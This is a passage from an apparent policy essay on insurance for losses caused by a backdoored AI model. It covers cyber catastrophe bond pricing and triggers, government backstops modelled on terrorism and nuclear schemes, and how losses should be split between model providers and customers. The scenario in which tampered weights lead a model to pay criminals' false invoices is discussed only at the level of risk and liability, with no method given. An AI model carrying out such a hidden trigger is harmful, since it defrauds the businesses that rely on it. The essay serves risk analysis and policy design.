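| January–September 2023 | Beazley | $71.5m, in three parts | Its own loss from one event |
| November 2023 | AXIS | $75m | Its own loss from one event |
| December 2023 | Chubb | $150m | Its own loss from one event |
| December 2023 | Beazley | $140m | Its own loss from one event |
| December 2023 | Swiss Re | $50m | The whole industry's loss from one event, as measured by PERILS |
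| April 2024 | Hannover Re | $13.75m | Length of an outage in a major US cloud provider's regions |
| May 2024 | Beazley | $160m | Its own loss from one event |
| September 2024 | Beazley | $210m | Its own loss from one event |
| December 2025 | Beazley | $300m | Its own loss from one event |

These bonds add up to about $1.2 billion, though the earliest have already ended. Beazley had $670 million in place after its December 2025 issue (Araullo, *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens*). By early September 2026, no insurer had issued a widely tradable cyber bond that year (Evans, 2026, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*). S&P attributed the market's small size to plentiful ordinary reinsurance (Willard, 2026, *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*). In late November, Beazley sought at least $200 million more (Evans,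 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*).

Beazley's 2025 bond is expensive protection. Its safest part, worth $140 million, pays out only after a single event has cost Beazley $1 billion. Modellers initially put the expected loss on this part at 0.82% a year, but investors receive 7%, more than eight times as much, on top of the return on the money in trust. The riskiest part pays investors 10.5%, about five times its expected loss, and starts covering Beazley's losses at $500 million. Even if Beazley insured all 400 invoice firms, their combined loss of $128 million would not reach that level.

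### A trigger for a hidden backdoor

Leung and colleagues note that nobody has agreed on a trigger for an AI catastrophe bond. They mention outages, withdrawn versions and suspended services as candidates, but none of these has to happen while criminals are using a backdoor. Hannover Re's outage trigger would fail for the same reason. A bond triggered by the model's withdrawal would at least pay after the backdoor was discovered and the provider withdrew the model, but it would pay the same amount whether criminals had stolen $1 million or $10 billion.

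A trigger based on the insurer's own losses would follow the thefts more closely, but the insurer would have to show that the thefts were one event. Timing is also a problem. Suppose a bond runs from 2026 to 2028, someone alters a model in 2027, and a researcher finds the backdoor in 2030. If the bond depends on the date of the alteration, the trust may have returned investors' money before anyone knows about the loss. If it depends on the date of discovery, the loss falls on investors in a later bond, even though the tampering happened before they invested.

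A workable trigger might require two observable events. A laboratory named in the contract would have to confirm that a file with a particular hash, or a dated version of a hosted model, contains a backdoor, and insurers would have to report claims traced to that backdoor above a set amount, perhaps $500 million, within two years. Holding investors' money in the trust for those two years would make the bond more expensive. The contract would also have to exclude backdoors that the insurer already knew about, because otherwise the insurer could keep a discovery secret until it had sold a bond.

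Investors may still hesitate to buy the bond. Pain found that they worry about cyber catastrophes that would also lower the value of their other assets. A backdoor in a leading model could do that, since investors might also own shares in AI companies.

### Terrorism and nuclear backstops

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies. Trout and colleagues recount that lenders still required the cover, so airlines grounded planes and developers stopped large building projects. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government reinsures catastrophic terrorism losses. The Treasury secretary decides whether to certify an event as an act of terrorism, and a cyberattack can qualify.

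Certification would rarely help with losses from a backdoor. Criminals who send false invoices want money, and their fraud would be hard to describe as terrorism. If nobody knew who had altered the model, the secretary would have little basis for a decision. Britain's Pool Re has covered physical damage from cyber terrorism since 2018. Its cover could include a fire that terrorists started through a backdoored furnace controller, but not stolen money.

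The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. The operator's private insurance pays roughly the first $500 million. All nuclear operators then jointly contribute up to about $13 billion, and the government backs both layers. Private insurers had refused to cover nuclear power on their own but entered the market once the law limited their share. Trout and colleagues add that the system has earned the government a modest net income.

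In the CSIS report, Gregory Allen prefers this model to the terrorism programme but says it would need major changes for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors at known sites, and one federal agency supervises them. A foundation model may be part of millions of business processes, with no common regulator.

### Allen's layered proposal

Allen proposes that Congress prepare a similar backstop for AI but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents, and state regulators would identify which losses businesses can't insure. Congress could then decide whether to create a backstop and how large to make it.

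Allen cites a sketch of the layers by Trout's team, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. Trout's team calls these proportions illustrative. If the fund held $20 billion, the government would pay nothing toward a $12.8 billion loss. For a $50 billion loss, private insurance would pay $0.5 billion, the industry fund $20 billion and the government $29.5 billion.

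The middle layer would be harder to fund than it is for nuclear power. Split among a hundred reactors, $13 billion is about $130 million each, but three model providers splitting $20 billion equally would each owe nearly $7 billion. Lawmakers would also have to decide who pays for losses caused by an altered open-weight model, because its developer may be abroad and may have given the model away.

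Allen wants the law to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be and who certifies them. Otherwise, he warns, lawsuits over what triggers the programme could take up its first decade. To include backdoors, the law would have to cover tampering by outsiders as well as defects in the provider's own work, and specify whether altered copies count. It would also need a rule for adding up thefts that happened over several years.

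### The case against a backstop

A government promise to pay for the worst losses gives companies less reason to prevent them. Trout and colleagues call the American terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. Layers reduce the problem, since providers and insurers lose their own money first, but they don't remove it. In the example above, a provider would pay nothing towards any part of a loss beyond $20.5 billion, so it would get that protection free unless the government charged for it.

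No AI loss has yet been large enough to show that private insurers need a government backstop. Legal scholars such as Abraham and Sharkey expect the market to develop without one. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and so would cost nothing. But even an unused backstop would be valuable to providers and insurers, who could hold less capital against a catastrophe while taxpayers carried the risk.

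Trout's team offers a better defence, which is that the government would probably step in anyway in an emergency and can't credibly promise not to. If it agrees to terms beforehand, it can charge premiums and require better security. This argument is convincing for an attack that shuts hospitals or stops payments across a country, but much weaker for a backdoor that criminals use to steal from companies, since governments do not usually repay businesses for fraud. For now, the case for collecting data and drafting definitions is much stronger than the case for committing public money.

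In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that call for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, according to CSIS. The stated aim is to speed up adoption, so the proposal reflects industrial policy more than a judgement about how large AI losses could be.

### Who should pay first

When someone tampers with a hosted model, it makes more sense for the provider to bear the first losses than the customer, who can't inspect or protect the weights. But contracts now place most of the loss on the customer.

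*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms, which would make a company pay even if it had not been careless. It also recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Making providers strictly liable for unauthorised changes to the models they host would give them a direct financial reason to prevent such changes. But $300 million of insurance would cover little more than 2% of a $12.8 billion loss. A very large provider might be able to pay the rest, but a small one would go bankrupt and leave its customers unpaid.

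The customer should still bear part of the loss, because it decides how much the model can pay without approval. Suppose a customer lets a hosted model send $320,000 to new suppliers when a sensible limit would have stopped the payments at $50,000. The provider could owe the first $50,000 and the customer could bear the other $270,000. If the provider owed everything, the customer would have little reason to set a limit.

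With a downloaded model, the order should usually be reversed, so that the firm using it, or the software vendor that chose it for the firm, pays first. A developer that published a sound file and its hash can't stop a stranger from uploading an altered copy, but a firm can check its copy against the hash in minutes. The developer would be the better party to pay if its own file already contained the backdoor, but a developer that gave the model away may have neither the money to pay nor a contract requiring it to.
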